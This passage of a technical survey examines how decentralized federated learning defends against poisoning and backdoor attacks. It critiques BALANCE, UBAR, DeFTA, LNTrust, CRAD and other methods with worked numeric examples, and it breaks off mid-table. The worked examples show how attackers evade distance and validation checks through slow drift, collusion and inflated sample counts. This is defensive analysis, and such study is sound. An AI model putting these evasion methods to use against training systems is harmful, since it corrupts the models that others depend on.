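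The defences do not seem to help much against well-designed backdoors. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) argues that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of DFL by testing it against fixed triggers and attackers that do not adapt. Its benchmark covers six backdoor attacks, including ones that learn the trigger pattern, and thirteen defences, including BALANCE, UBAR and DFL-Dual. By default, there are 20 participants with ten neighbours each, and three of the participants are malicious and poison a quarter of their own data. The paper concludes that both the defences made for DFL and those adapted from the server setting fail when as few as 15% of participants are malicious, especially when data are heterogeneous. Three of the adapted defences had held the backdoor's success rate to between 16% and 21% with a server, so good results in that setting are a poor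 guide to how a defence will perform in DFL.

The benchmark differs from the BALANCE paper in two ways that complicate the comparison. It gives every participant a different starting model, the condition under which BALANCE's published success was hard to explain. Bouchiha and colleagues also presumably tested their own versions of BALANCE, UBAR and DFL-Dual, since they complain that these methods have no public, reproducible code.

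*Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, compares Sentinel, a DFL defence that filters by similarity, with norm clipping, which limits each neighbour's influence. Donev trained 16 participants, three of them malicious, on CIFAR-10 for 300 rounds. Each participant had three neighbours. Sentinel rejects updates with low cosine similarity to the receiver's own, gives less weight to those that raise the loss on validation data, and rescales the rest. Norm clipping shortens any neighbour's update that is longer than a fixed limit, and an adaptive version adjusts the limit to the neighbour's recent behaviour. The table gives percentages, for IID data before the slash and non-IID data after it.

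| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success | Accuracy, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 / 63 | 73 / 63 | 85 / 85 | 10 / 10 |
| Sentinel | 73 / 64 | 72 / 62 | 85 / 86 | 10 / 10 |
| Norm clipping | 57 / 44 | 57 / 42 | 21 / 23 | 54 / 42 |
| Adaptive norm clipping | 58 / 44 | 58 / 41 | 7 / 18 | 56 / 41 |

Sentinel did nothing to stop the backdoor attack, but accuracy stayed almost unchanged, so a participant monitoring only its accuracy would have thought nothing was wrong. Under label flipping, Sentinel's failure was visible because accuracy was no better than guessing. Clipping worked against both attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 15 or 16 points on IID data and about 19 points on non-IID data, even without an attack.

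Donev blames Sentinel's failure on partial model sharing. To protect privacy, each neighbour received only a third of the parameters, so Sentinel computed cosine similarity on incomplete models. This explanation is plausible, but the thesis has no run with whole models, so its results don't separate the effect of partial sharing from the general weakness of similarity against backdoors.

The clipping results also need caution. Donev limited each neighbour's update to a norm of 0.1, a tenth of the limit for the receiver's own. This may have let through so little of the neighbours' updates that participants were training almost alone, and the thesis gives no local-only baseline to check this against. The collapse under label flipping is also surprisingly complete for three participants with wrong labels, since label flipping barely affected plain averaging in Fang and colleagues' digit experiments.

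### Slow drift inside the radius

A neighbour that passes the test every round can do its harm gradually. BALANCE's settings limit how fast. With α = 0.5, one bad neighbour among ten accepted ones has a weight of 0.05. In the first round its model can lie at most 0.3 · ‖x_i‖ from the receiver's, so its one-round influence is at most

0.05 × 0.3 · ‖x_i‖ = 0.015 · ‖x_i‖

or 1.5% of the receiver's norm. The limit falls with the radius, to about 0.55% in the last round. If the norm stays constant, the limits over 2,000 rounds add up to

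0.015 · Σ_t exp(−t/2,000) ≈ 0.015 × 2,000 × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 19

times the norm. This is a worst-case sum, not a forecast. It assumes that the neighbour pushes as far as it can in the same direction every round and that nothing pulls the receiver back, whereas honest training and honest neighbours both do.

Honest neighbours pull the receiver back less when they are under attack too. The other nine hold 0.45 of the weight, so if they stay where they are, they undo 45% of the receiver's displacement each round. At the first-round limit, push and pull balance when the displacement reaches 0.015/0.45 ≈ 3.3% of the norm, far below 19 norms. But if each of the nine also has a malicious neighbour pushing in the same direction, they all move together and the pull disappears. With 4 malicious participants out of 20 and ten neighbours each, as in Fang and colleagues' main experiment, an honest participant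 has about two malicious neighbours on average.

In that case, only honest training counteracts the drift. If training removes 10% of the displacement each round, a push of 1.5% of the norm per round levels off at a displacement of 15% of the norm. If training removes only 1%, the displacement levels off at 150%. Training corrects drift strongly when the drift raises the loss on honest data, which may be why BALANCE survived the adaptive attack. It does almost nothing to correct a change that honest data do not reveal, such as the altered corner weights.

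*FedFG* (2026) describes model-poisoning attacks that steer a model over several rounds towards a low-accuracy state chosen by the attacker. A peer can also drift without an attacker. If the model of the camera with the clouding lens moves away from a healthy receiver's by 0.1% of the norm each round, it stays within BALANCE's radius for about 260 rounds. The test compares the two models only in the current round and keeps no record of earlier gaps, so it can't detect that the gap has grown every round.

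### A receiver that has itself drifted

BALANCE uses the receiver's own model as the reference, which works only while that model is healthy. A receiver that has drifted will favour neighbours that have drifted in the same way.

Take the last round of training, when a receiver with norm 20 accepts models within about 2.2 of its own. Measure positions along one harmful direction, with healthy models at 0. The receiver has drifted to 2.5. Nine of its neighbours are healthy, and the tenth, which has the same fault, is at 4. The receiver rejects the nine healthy models because they are 2.5 away, and accepts the faulty one, which is 1.5 away. BALANCE then gives this neighbour all of the weight available to neighbours, and the receiver moves to

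0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.25

Plain averaging would have brought the receiver back towards the healthy models, to 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.45. Here the defence drives it further away from them.

Averaging normally pulls a receiver back long before it gets this far. But if a participant loses its connection and keeps training on data from a failing sensor, nothing pulls it back until it reconnects, and by then it may reject every healthy peer. Fang and colleagues tested a mild version of this by giving each participant a 20% chance of dropping out of any round. BALANCE's error stayed at 0.11 or 0.12. But absences lasted only 1.25 rounds on average, and the honest participants had correct data throughout.

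Adding a loss test, as UBAR does, is unlikely to help a receiver with a failing sensor, because the receiver would run the test on the same faulty data.

### Colluders that agree with one another

A receiver can compare each neighbour's model with the median of its neighbours' models instead of with its own, but colluders can shift that median even without a majority. Suppose six honest neighbours hold the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some parameter, with a median of 2.5, and four colluders all send 6. The median of all ten values is 4.5, so the colluders, each 1.5 away, look more typical than the average honest neighbour, which is about 2.2 away.

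In *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, Bouhaddi and Adi simulated 50 participants classifying handwritten digits. Each participant scored its neighbours by their distance from the coordinate-wise median and smoothed the scores over rounds. The paper calls the smoothed score a reputation, but it measures only similarity. The receiver under study detected more than 65% of malicious neighbours when there was one attacker, 42% when a coalition made up 40% of its neighbours, and 18% when all of them were malicious. Participants averaged only about four neighbours, so these percentages describe very small coalitions.

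In Bouhaddi and Adi's method, a receiver flags possible collusion when its neighbours' models are unusually alike, most of those neighbours have high scores, and its own loss is still high. It then gives its own model a weight of at least 0.95 for ten rounds. Together with the scores, this raised detection above 90% in every scenario. The loss is useful because it doesn't come from comparing models. However, a backdoor leaves the loss on ordinary data low, so this check would probably never detect colluders who plant one.

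FoolsGold, an older defence from the server setting, reverses the usual logic by penalising similarity. *FedFG* describes it as giving less weight to participants whose gradients closely resemble each other across rounds, on the assumption that they are colluding. This requires honest participants to be less alike than the colluders, so the method could wrongly down-weight two honest hospitals with similar patients.

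BALANCE compares each neighbour only with the receiver, so colluders don't pass more easily by agreeing with each other, but their effects on the receiver's model do add up. If all ten accepted neighbours collude, the first-round limit on that combined effect rises from 1.5% of the norm to 15%.

### Honest peers that look suspicious

A receiver that weights peers by similarity can also make the opposite mistake and reject an honest neighbour because its data are rare. Some of the most useful models a receiver can get are unlike its own. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, each participant has images of only three digits. A participant with only 0, 1 and 2 must learn the other seven digits from neighbours that trained on entirely different images.

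Several rules did badly in this run even though it had no attackers. The worst-off participant had an error of 0.10 with undefended plain averaging, but 0.42 with UBAR, 0.46 with Krum (which keeps only the model closest to the models nearest to it), and 0.56 with the coordinate-wise median. BALANCE matched plain averaging, probably because its radius was wide enough to accept nearly every peer's model.

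Similarity weighting can also reject a peer that is the first to meet a real change. In a network of traffic cameras, for example, snow might reach the northernmost camera first, late in training. Its model adapts and moves outside its neighbours' acceptance radius, so they reject it. The rejection is usually mutual, because the distance is the same in both directions and the models' norms are similar. The northern camera therefore loses its neighbours' help while it is adapting to snow. When the snow moves south, the other cameras have to adapt without help from the model that has already done so.

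A distance test can't distinguish this camera from the one with the clouding lens. Both models move steadily away from the others, and the cameras differ in their data, which the receiver can't access.

### Tighter radii, momentum and longer comparisons

The simplest defence against slow drift is a smaller radius r, which reduces the worst-case sum only in proportion. Cutting r from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the sum from 19 times the norm to about 6 times. Keeping it below 10% of the norm over the whole run would require an r of about 0.0016, and the receiver would then reject nearly all its neighbours. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the sum to about 4 times the norm by giving neighbours less weight, but the receiver also learns less from them. Fang and colleagues found an error of 0.10 with α = 0.9 and 0.05 with α = 0.1 under the Gaussian attack, which BALANCE filters out easily.

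A radius can also adapt to the neighbourhood. Bouchiha and colleagues include ABALANCE, a variant of BALANCE whose radius starts from the median distance of the received models plus a measure of how much those distances vary. This tolerates larger differences between honest peers early on, when non-IID data keep their models apart. The radius can never grow from one round to the next, so ABALANCE would not widen it for the cameras when the snow arrived. Colluders can also influence the median distance, as in the previous example.

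Momentum makes honest updates less noisy, because each honest participant steps along a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. If the average keeps 90% of its old value each round, and the noise is independent between rounds, random variation falls to √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 23% of what it was, which leaves less room for an attack to hide within it. This mainly helps rules that compare updates. It helps less with rules that compare whole models, because over many rounds the smoothed steps still add up to nearly the same total, so the models end up about as far apart as before. Momentum also doesn't remove differences caused by non-IID data, because they do not average out.

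Comparing neighbours over several rounds can expose a small, steady push from an attacker. Suppose honest differences have length 1 and point in a random direction each round, while the attacker always adds 0.3 in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the honest differences add up to a length of about √100 = 10, while the attacker's push adds up to 30, three times as large.

This works only if the receiver adds up the differences themselves before measuring the total. TrustChain, by Hallaji and colleagues, instead measures the cosine similarity between each participant's model and the aggregated model in each round, then averages these scores over a window of past rounds, giving recent rounds more weight. A participant whose poisoned updates score 0.96 in every round also averages 0.96, however long the window is. WFAgg's history filter has a similar weakness, because it looks for unusual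 changes in a neighbour's behaviour, and a neighbour that drifts at a constant speed never makes one.

Even with a well-designed sum, a receiver cannot distinguish a persistent attacker from an honest peer with persistently unusual data. It needs evidence of how the difference affects the model's behaviour. Biswas and colleagues' method, ARGUS, works backwards from each received model to find a small input pattern that would act as a trigger. A single receiver's search produces many false alarms, because a neighbour whose data come mostly from one class also pushes predictions towards that class, which looks like a backdoor. But when several of the sender's neighbours run the search on their own data, a real backdoor leads them to similar patterns, while their false alarms look unrelated. ARGUS rejects a model only if enough of these neighbours report a matching trigger.

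In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, ARGUS cut the backdoor's success rate from over 70% to below 7%, and its accuracy was within five points of a defence given the attackers' identities. Its advantage over the other defences grew as the data became more heterogeneous, which is where similarity does worst. However, ARGUS assumes that every participant has enough honest neighbours to confirm an alarm and that all the attackers share one trigger, and most of the tests used small patches of pixels as triggers.

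## How can a receiver measure a neighbour's reliability without a server?

The most direct way for a receiver to measure a neighbour's reliability is to run the neighbour's model on the receiver's own labelled data and count the mistakes. This exposes harm that a distance test misses. For example, a small change that makes a model misread every 7 may leave it inside BALANCE's radius, but the model will still get the receiver's 7s wrong. Every participant in DFL has some data for this test, which a server usually lacks.

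Ideally, the receiver uses a validation set, which consists of examples it has kept out of training. Its own model has adapted to the training examples, which gives it an unfair advantage on them. Suppose the receiver's loss is 0.05 on its training images and 0.30 on new ones, while a neighbour's loss is 0.25 on both. The neighbour's model is better on new images, but the receiver would reject it if it compared the two models on its training images.

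### Keeping the models with a low loss

UBAR, which tests the loss of the nearest models, takes this risk. In UBAR's original paper, *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the receiver computes these losses on training data. According to *Basil* (2021), a paper on a competing method, the receiver then averages only the models with a lower loss than its own. The UBAR paper accepts that some Byzantine models will pass the distance step.

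The paper also argues that Byzantine peers can never manipulate the baseline, because it comes from the receiver's own data. This claim is too strong, since the receiver's model already contains whatever it averaged in from peers during earlier rounds.

UBAR's loss test works badly when participants have different data. If a participant has only images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, a model trained on 3 to 9 will get nearly all of them wrong, so the participant rejects a model that could help it learn the missing digits. This probably explains much of UBAR's error of 0.42 in Fang and colleagues' attack-free run with three digits per participant. The rejection is correct if the participant only ever needs to recognise 0, 1 and 2. But a validation score measures how useful a model is on the receiver's current data, which may not represent the task it needs to learn.

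*DFedReweighting* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) drops the distance step. Each receiver scores every model, including its own, on a small sample of the receiver's training data, and can choose the measure and the weighting to suit its goal. To resist attacks, it gives zero weight to any model whose loss on that sample is above the mean.

Colluders can move that mean. Suppose the receiver's own model has a loss of 0.2, and its neighbours' models have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, the last one poisoned. The mean of all four is 0.475, so the receiver rejects the poisoned model. If a second attacker sends a useless model with a loss of 100, the mean rises to about 20, and the receiver rejects the useless model but accepts the poisoned one.

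The published formula makes this worse, because it weights the accepted models in proportion to their losses. The poisoned model would get 1.0/1.9 ≈ 53% of the total weight, and the receiver's own model, the best of the four, about 11%. The formula may be a misprint, since the stated aim is to suppress models with a high loss.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with BALANCE on a simple classifier, with ten honest participants and two Byzantine ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on pictures of clothing, with BALANCE before the slash and DFedReweighting after it. The sign-flipping attack multiplies a model's parameters by −10.

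| Data | Gaussian | Sign flipping | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 81.7 / 81.3 | 83.5 / 83.5 | 55.8 / 83.5 |
| Mildly uneven | 82.7 / 76.6 | 83.3 / 82.5 | 63.8 / 80.7 |
| Very uneven | 67.4 / 65.2 | 79.9 / 78.3 | 78.7 / 59.1 |
| Four classes each | 74.0 / 72.3 | 82.5 / 82.0 | 30.7 / 82.0 |

BALANCE does slightly better against the two crude attacks. Against "a little is enough", which keeps poisoned models close to honest ones, the loss test does much better in three of the four rows, as one would hope from a test of performance. In the remaining row it is 20 points behind, perhaps because very uneven data gave honest models high losses too. BALANCE ran with r = 2 here, so the results are little guide to how it would do with the much stricter r = 0.3.

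The paper's theorem that the method converges at a linear rate on bowl-shaped losses is wrong as stated. A counterexample is a single participant with no neighbours, one parameter w, a loss of w²/2 and a starting value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step moves w to 0.99, so the squared error is 0.9801, which exceeds the theorem's bound of (1 − 0.03) + 0.01² = 0.9701. The mistake is that the proof uses an upper bound on a term it subtracts, where it needs a lower bound. The proof also assumes that every received model comes from a genuine training step, so even a corrected version would not cover Byzantine peers.

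### Judging neighbours by the result of averaging

A model that does badly alone can still improve an average, so *DeFTA* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2022) scores neighbours by the result of averaging their models. In each round, the receiver averages the models of a random sample of its neighbours, trains on its own data and checks how its training loss has changed since the previous round. If the loss fell, it raises the sampled neighbours' confidence scores in proportion to their aggregation weights. If the loss rose, it lowers them in the same way. For example, if the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and two sampled neighbours each have a weight of 0.4, each one's score rises by 0.04.

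Two neighbours sampled in the same round gain the same amount of confidence, even if one helped and the other did harm. The method relies on random sampling to separate them over many rounds, as they appear in different combinations. A neighbour that only slows learning is harder to detect. Suppose the loss would have fallen by 0.10 without a poisoned model and falls by 0.06 with it. The poisoned model has reduced the receiver's progress by 40%, but its sender still gains confidence because the loss fell.

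The receiver uses its confidence scores to set the probability of sampling each neighbour. It multiplies positive scores by 0.2, leaves negative ones unchanged, and applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each resulting score and divides by the total. With three neighbours at 1 and a fourth at −3, the fourth's probability is e^(−3)/(3e^(0.2) + e^(−3)) ≈ 1.3% in a single draw. The factor of 0.2 stops neighbours with high early scores from dominating the sampling. A neighbour with a score of 5 is about 2.2 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 1, whereas a plain softmax would make it 55 times as likely.

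Averaging in a sufficiently bad model just once ruins the receiver's own model. DeFTA keeps a backup of the receiver's model from the round with the lowest loss, restores it after such damage and trains it for one more step. The published algorithm then sets the rise in loss to infinity. Taken literally, this lowers the receiver's confidence in every neighbour sampled that round to minus infinity, so it would never sample any of them again, including the honest ones.

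In the experiments, 20 honest participants trained on non-IID data alongside up to 40 malicious ones, which sent models with random noise added. Without a defence, a single malicious participant reduced accuracy to chance on every image task. With DeFTA, average accuracy on handwritten digits was 97% with zero or one attacker and 91% with 40. On CIFAR-10, a small network's accuracy fell from 49% without attackers to 23% with 40. The digit results therefore support the paper's claim of great resilience when two thirds of participants are malicious much better than the CIFAR-10 results do. Even on the digits, the spread with 40 attackers was 19 percentage points, which suggests that training failed completely for a few participants.

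Random noise is also an easy attack to detect, and a distance test would probably have caught it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their system cuts off honest peers whose data are notably different, and recommend choosing neighbours with similar data from the start.

### Weighting predictions instead of parameters

*Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses trust to combine predictions. In its method, LNTrust, participants never exchange models. The receiver sends each neighbour its validation images without the labels, and the neighbour returns its predicted probabilities. The receiver then computes the neighbour's accuracy for each class.

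These accuracies feed a small neural network, the trust model, which has six inputs for each neighbour:

- its average accuracy over all classes
- its accuracy weighted by how common each class is in the receiver's data
- two measures of how closely its mix of classes matches the receiver's
- a measure of how evenly its predictions spread over the classes
- its number of links

The trust model turns the inputs into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The receiver trains the trust model on its own validation labels to make the weighted combination of everyone's predictions as accurate as possible.

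Weighting predictions limits a neighbour's influence automatically. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a neighbour with weight 0.05 can change the combined probability of any class by at most 0.05, whatever it sends. With the same weight on parameters, a model at distance 1,000 moved the receiver by 50. However, weighting predictions requires the receiver to query its neighbours whenever it makes a prediction and to show them its images, which federated learning normally keeps private.

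Lanier and colleagues tested LNTrust with 50 participants that had about four neighbours each and unevenly distributed classes. On CIFAR-10, LNTrust reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for training alone and 79.5% for the best competing method that also exchanged only predictions. On satellite photographs of land use, divided by region, it reached 96.7%, compared with 94.2% for training alone. In a denser network where all participants used the same type of model, plain parameter averaging was more accurate than LNTrust (87.0% versus 84.4%).

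A simpler rule that weights neighbours by their validation accuracy in each class reached 84.9% in the sparse CIFAR-10 test. Most of the improvement over training alone therefore seems to come from checking neighbours on the receiver's data, and the learned trust model adds a little more.

The receiver also trains its own model to reproduce its neighbours' combined predictions on unlabelled images, a technique called distillation. A trust gate weakens this training signal when the neighbours are less accurate than the receiver on the validation images. It multiplies the signal's strength by the ratio of the neighbours' weighted accuracy to the receiver's, up to a maximum of 1. If the neighbours score 60% and the receiver 80%, the signal keeps 75% of its strength.

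The gate did not improve accuracy. With about 50 validation examples per participant, accuracy was 82.5% with the gate and 83.5% without it, a difference that could be partly chance because there were only three runs. Lanier and colleagues keep the gate anyway and describe the lost point as the price of a guarantee about the worst case. They prove that the receiver's parameters can't drift further from where training alone would have taken them than

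exp(Σ_t η_t β_t) · Σ_t (η′_t λ_t G_t)

where η_t and η′_t are the learning rates for the receiver's own data and for distillation, β_t measures how sharply the loss surface curves, G_t is the largest distillation gradient, and λ_t is the strength of the signal after gating.

The guarantee is a weak reason to keep the gate. Without the gate, λ_t takes its full value, so the drift still has a limit. If the neighbours score 10% and the receiver 80%, the gate lowers the limit only to an eighth of that. The exponential factor can also reach e^20, or nearly 500 million, after 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and β_t = 10. The paper's account of the ablation describes a stricter gate, which skips distillation when the neighbours' combined loss is higher than the receiver's. That would give real protection against a bad group of neighbours, but none of the experiments included malicious neighbours,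 so they measured only the gate's drawbacks.

### Reported accuracy and agreement

A receiver can also use the accuracy its peers report. In *CRAD* (Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues, 2026), each participant sends its model, its accuracy on each class of its own validation data, and the number of examples used to measure each accuracy. The receiver runs the models on its training images and learns from their combined predictions. For each class, it drops peers with too few examples, then those whose predictions are furthest from the peers' consensus. It weights each remaining peer by the precision of its reported accuracy, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. The variance shrinks roughly as 1/n for n examples, so a peer with ten times as many examples gets about ten times the weight.

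CRAD's formula weights a peer by how precisely its accuracy is estimated, not by how high that accuracy is. A peer that gets 90 of 100 examples right has the same weight, about 1,000, as one that gets 10 right, because the two estimates are equally precise. Bilbeisi and colleagues recognise this and rely on the consensus filter to remove the second peer.

The filter offers little protection against a peer that lies. Suppose four honest peers each report 90% accuracy on 100 examples, and a fifth falsely claims 90% on 10,000. The false claim gives the fifth peer a weight of about 100,000. CRAD also uses these weights to form the consensus, so the liar supplies 96% of it. The filter then keeps the liar and the two honest peers nearest to it, and the liar gets 98% of the final weight.

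With ten honest participants and very uneven data, the method reached 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.2% for weighting all peers equally. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it reached 48.2%, compared with 41.5% for equal weighting. These figures come from a single random seed.

The filter can also remove the best peer. On one bird photograph, the peers' consensus gave the correct answer a probability of 38%. The peer with the most bird images gave it 61%, but the filter dropped that peer for being too far from the consensus, and the final probability fell to 24%.

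*Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, 2023) bases trust on agreement with the receiver. All participants make predictions on a shared set of unlabelled examples, and each gives more weight to those whose predictions have a higher cosine similarity to its own. The shared examples can cover cases that are missing from the receiver's data, such as the digits 3 to 9. But a receiver with a faulty model will trust peers that make the same mistakes. Fan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all participants end up making the same predictions on the shared examples, but those predictions may still be wrong.

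Fan and colleagues' score is therefore also a similarity measure by the definition used here, though it compares behaviour instead of parameters. CRAD's filter measures agreement with the other peers, and its weights depend on what peers report. UBAR's second step, DFedReweighting and LNTrust's accuracies all use the receiver's labels, so they can favour a neighbour that is right when the receiver is wrong. DeFTA also uses the labels, but only to evaluate the averaged model.

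### How much can 100 examples show?

Validation sets are often small, because examples held out for validation can't be used for training. Suppose a neighbour's true accuracy is 90%. On n examples, the standard error (the typical chance error in the measured accuracy) is √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 3 percentage points for n = 100. The neighbour will often score around 87% or 93% by chance.

Now compare it with a second neighbour whose true accuracy is 87%. Running both models on the same images helps, because both will get the easy ones right. Say that only the better model is right on 5.5% of images, and only the worse one on 2.5%. The standard error of the difference is then

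√((0.055 + 0.025 − 0.03²)/100) ≈ 2.8 points

which is almost as large as the true difference of 3 points. The worse model would do at least as well as the better one in nearly one test out of five. For the difference to be two standard errors, a common threshold for taking it seriously, the receiver would need about 350 examples. It would need about 900 if the models made their mistakes independently.

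With many neighbours, chance also produces false rankings. If ten neighbours are all exactly 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, their best and worst scores on 100 examples will typically be about 9 percentage points apart. Scores for separate classes are noisier because each uses fewer examples. If the 100 examples are spread evenly over ten classes, each class score is based on ten examples and has a standard error of 9.5 points.

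LNTrust gained more accuracy with a larger validation set. With about 50 examples, its combined predictions were 3.5 points more accurate than the participants' models had been before collaborating, and with four times as many, the gain was 9.5 points. Lanier and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned weights can fall short of the best possible ones. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of validation examples, but it is very loose. With ten neighbours and the loss capped at 2.3, its main term exceeds the cap until the validation set has about 1,450 examples.

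Testing again in the next round does not help much if the receiver uses the same 100 images. A neighbour's model changes little between rounds, so it will mostly get the same images right and wrong. If the set happens to contain an unusually large share of images that the model gets wrong, every test will underestimate the neighbour's accuracy. Fifty independent tests would cut the standard error from 3 points to 0.4, but fifty tests on the same images leave it close to 3. A receiver with 1,000 held-out images could draw a different 100 each round, which would gradually lower the standard error of its average to about 0.95 points, the limit for 1,000 images. Any score that accumulates over many rounds can therefore look much more reliable than it is if the rounds reuse the same images.

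A small validation set is bad at ranking decent models, but a receiver can still use it to catch a ruined one. A model that guesses among ten digits scores about 10%, and even 20 images are enough to tell that from 90%.

### What validation sees and misses

The camera with the clouding lens was hard to catch with a distance test because its model changed so slowly. A healthy receiver can instead test the model's accuracy on the receiver's own images, where losses add up however slowly the parameters change. If accuracy falls by 0.1 points per round, it will have fallen by 9 points after 90 rounds. That is three standard errors on 100 images, which gives the receiver good reason to reduce the camera's weight.

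The camera that saw snow first is a harder case. Suppose its model is right on 85% of images in any weather, while a neighbour's model is right on 90% of clear images and 50% of snowy ones. On a validation set collected in summer, the northern camera's model scores 5 points lower than the neighbour's. If half the images showed snow, it would score 15 points higher, 85% to 70%. A receiver with an outdated validation set therefore underrates a peer that has met new conditions first, and can correct this only by labelling new images.

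A receiver whose own sensor is failing will even rate models that have adapted to the fault above healthy ones.

Backdoors pass validation because the validation images don't contain the trigger. The digit recogniser with the altered corner weights makes the same predictions as before on ordinary images, so its loss is unchanged. More validation images wouldn't help unless some had white corners.

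A validation score can make a backdoor spread faster. An attacker with plenty of good data can train an excellent model, add the backdoor and still get a high score. If the score raises the attacker's weight from 0.05 to 0.1 for every honest participant, they adopt half of the attacker's change in 7 rounds instead of 14.

An attacker has even more freedom when it answers queries, as in LNTrust, instead of sending a model. If it can distinguish test queries from later ones, it can return good answers during testing and bad ones afterwards. A receiver that holds the model at least knows that it is testing the same model it will average.

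### The computing cost

The receiver must run each neighbour's model on every validation example. Each run, called a forward pass, takes about 2P arithmetic operations in a fully connected neural network with P parameters, because the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result. Testing one neighbour on 100 examples therefore takes about 200P operations, while computing the distance between two models takes about 3P. Validation takes nearly 70 times as much computation, and the ratio is higher for image networks that apply each parameter at many positions.

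Testing a few neighbours takes a moderate amount of computation compared with training. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation per example as a forward pass, so one pass through 1,000 training examples takes about 6,000P. Testing ten neighbours on 100 examples each adds 2,000P, or a third as much. Testing 299 neighbours would add about 60,000P, ten times as much as the training.

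The methods reduce this computation in different ways. UBAR tests only the neighbours on its shortlist, and DFedReweighting uses only a sample of the receiver's data. DeFTA needs no extra forward passes, because it uses the training loss that the receiver computes anyway. LNTrust moves the work to the neighbours and doesn't repeat it every round. In its experiments, accuracy was about the same whether participants retested their neighbours every round or every 15 rounds. But all those neighbours were honest, and an attacker could do a lot of harm in the 14 rounds between tests.

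## How is a trust score turned into a weight?

A receiver uses a weight function to turn its trust score for each neighbour, T_ij, into an aggregation weight, w_ij, which sets how much of that neighbour's model it averages into its own. The choice of function can matter as much as the score. For the same set of scores, different functions can give a distrusted neighbour anywhere from zero to a fifth of the total weight.

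A receiver might have five neighbours with trust scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The first three look reliable, the fourth is doubtful and the fifth is probably harmful.

### Five weight functions

**Proportional.** The simplest function divides each score by the sum of all the scores:

w_ij = T_ij / Σ_k T_ik

The scores sum to 3, so the weights are 0.30, 0.30, 0.27, 0.10 and 0.03. If the receiver reserves a share α for its own model, it multiplies these weights by 1 − α. The slope (how fast the weight changes with the score) is (S − T_ij)/S², where S is the sum of the scores. The slope for the fourth neighbour is 0.30, so overrating it by 0.02 adds 0.006 to its weight. Each weight also depends on the other neighbours' scores. If the first neighbour's score drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the fifth neighbour's weight rises from 0.033 to 0.04, although its own score is still 0.1.

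**Softmax.** DeFTA and LNTrust use a softmax, which can include a factor b that sets how strongly it favours high scores:

w_ij = e^(b·T_ij) / Σ_k e^(b·T_ik)

The slope is b · w_ij · (1 − w_ij). *FedMHAR* (2026), a server-based method for recognising human activities, uses b = 2 in one step of its weighting. In the example, this gives weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.06. With b = 2 and scores between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another, so even a neighbour with a trust score of zero keeps a noticeable share. A larger b separates neighbours better but also magnifies chance differences in their scores. Two equally good neighbours tested on 100 images can easily score 0.87 and 0.93. The luckier one gets 1.13 times the other's weight with b = 2, 1.8 times with b = 10 and 20 times with b = 50.

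*FedMHAR* also sets a minimum trust level so that the server never excludes a client completely. This protects honest clients that do badly for a while, but it guarantees an attacker a weight above zero. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any weight above zero lets an attacker control a plain weighted sum.

With a **hard threshold**, the receiver gives zero weight to neighbours that score below θ and normalises the scores of the rest. With θ = 0.5, the weights are 0.35, 0.35, 0.31, 0 and 0. The slope is zero below the threshold and the same as for the proportional rule above it, but the weight jumps at the threshold itself. The fourth neighbour would get no weight if it scored 0.49. If it scored 0.51, it would get 0.16, and the weights of the two best neighbours would fall from 0.35 to 0.29. Chance errors on 100 images are often larger than 0.02, so a neighbour whose true score is near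 0.5 could be included in the average one round and excluded the next.

**Ramp with a ceiling.** A ramp replaces the jump with a gradual rise from zero at a low score l to a ceiling c at a high score h:

w_ij = c · (T_ij − l)/(h − l), but never below 0 or above c

The receiver keeps the weight not given to its neighbours. With l = 0.2, h = 0.8 and c = 0.15, the neighbours' weights are 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.025 and 0, which leaves 0.525 for the receiver. The slope is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, so an error of 0.02 in a trust score changes the neighbour's weight by at most 0.005.

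*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar function for a server. A client gets no weight if its reputation is below θ/2, a weight equal to its reputation divided by θ if its reputation is between θ/2 and θ, and full weight above θ. The weight still jumps from 0 to 0.5 at θ/2. However, the paper's aggregation formula doesn't use this function. The formula normalises each client's reputation times its number of examples, which amounts to a hard threshold at θ/2. The published formula for θ also lowers the threshold when more clients look suspicious, so a large attack would make the test more lenient.

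**Capped line.** The last function multiplies each score by a constant and returns the remainder to the receiver:

w_ij = c · T_ij, and w_ii = 1 − c · Σ_j T_ij

With c = 0.15, the weights are 0.135, 0.135, 0.12, 0.045 and 0.015, and the receiver's own weight is 0.55. The slope is always 0.15, so an error of 0.02 in any score changes its weight by 0.003. c must be at most 1 divided by the number of neighbours, or the receiver's own weight could become negative.

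| Weight function | T = 0.9 | T = 0.9 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.1 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Softmax, b = 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0 |
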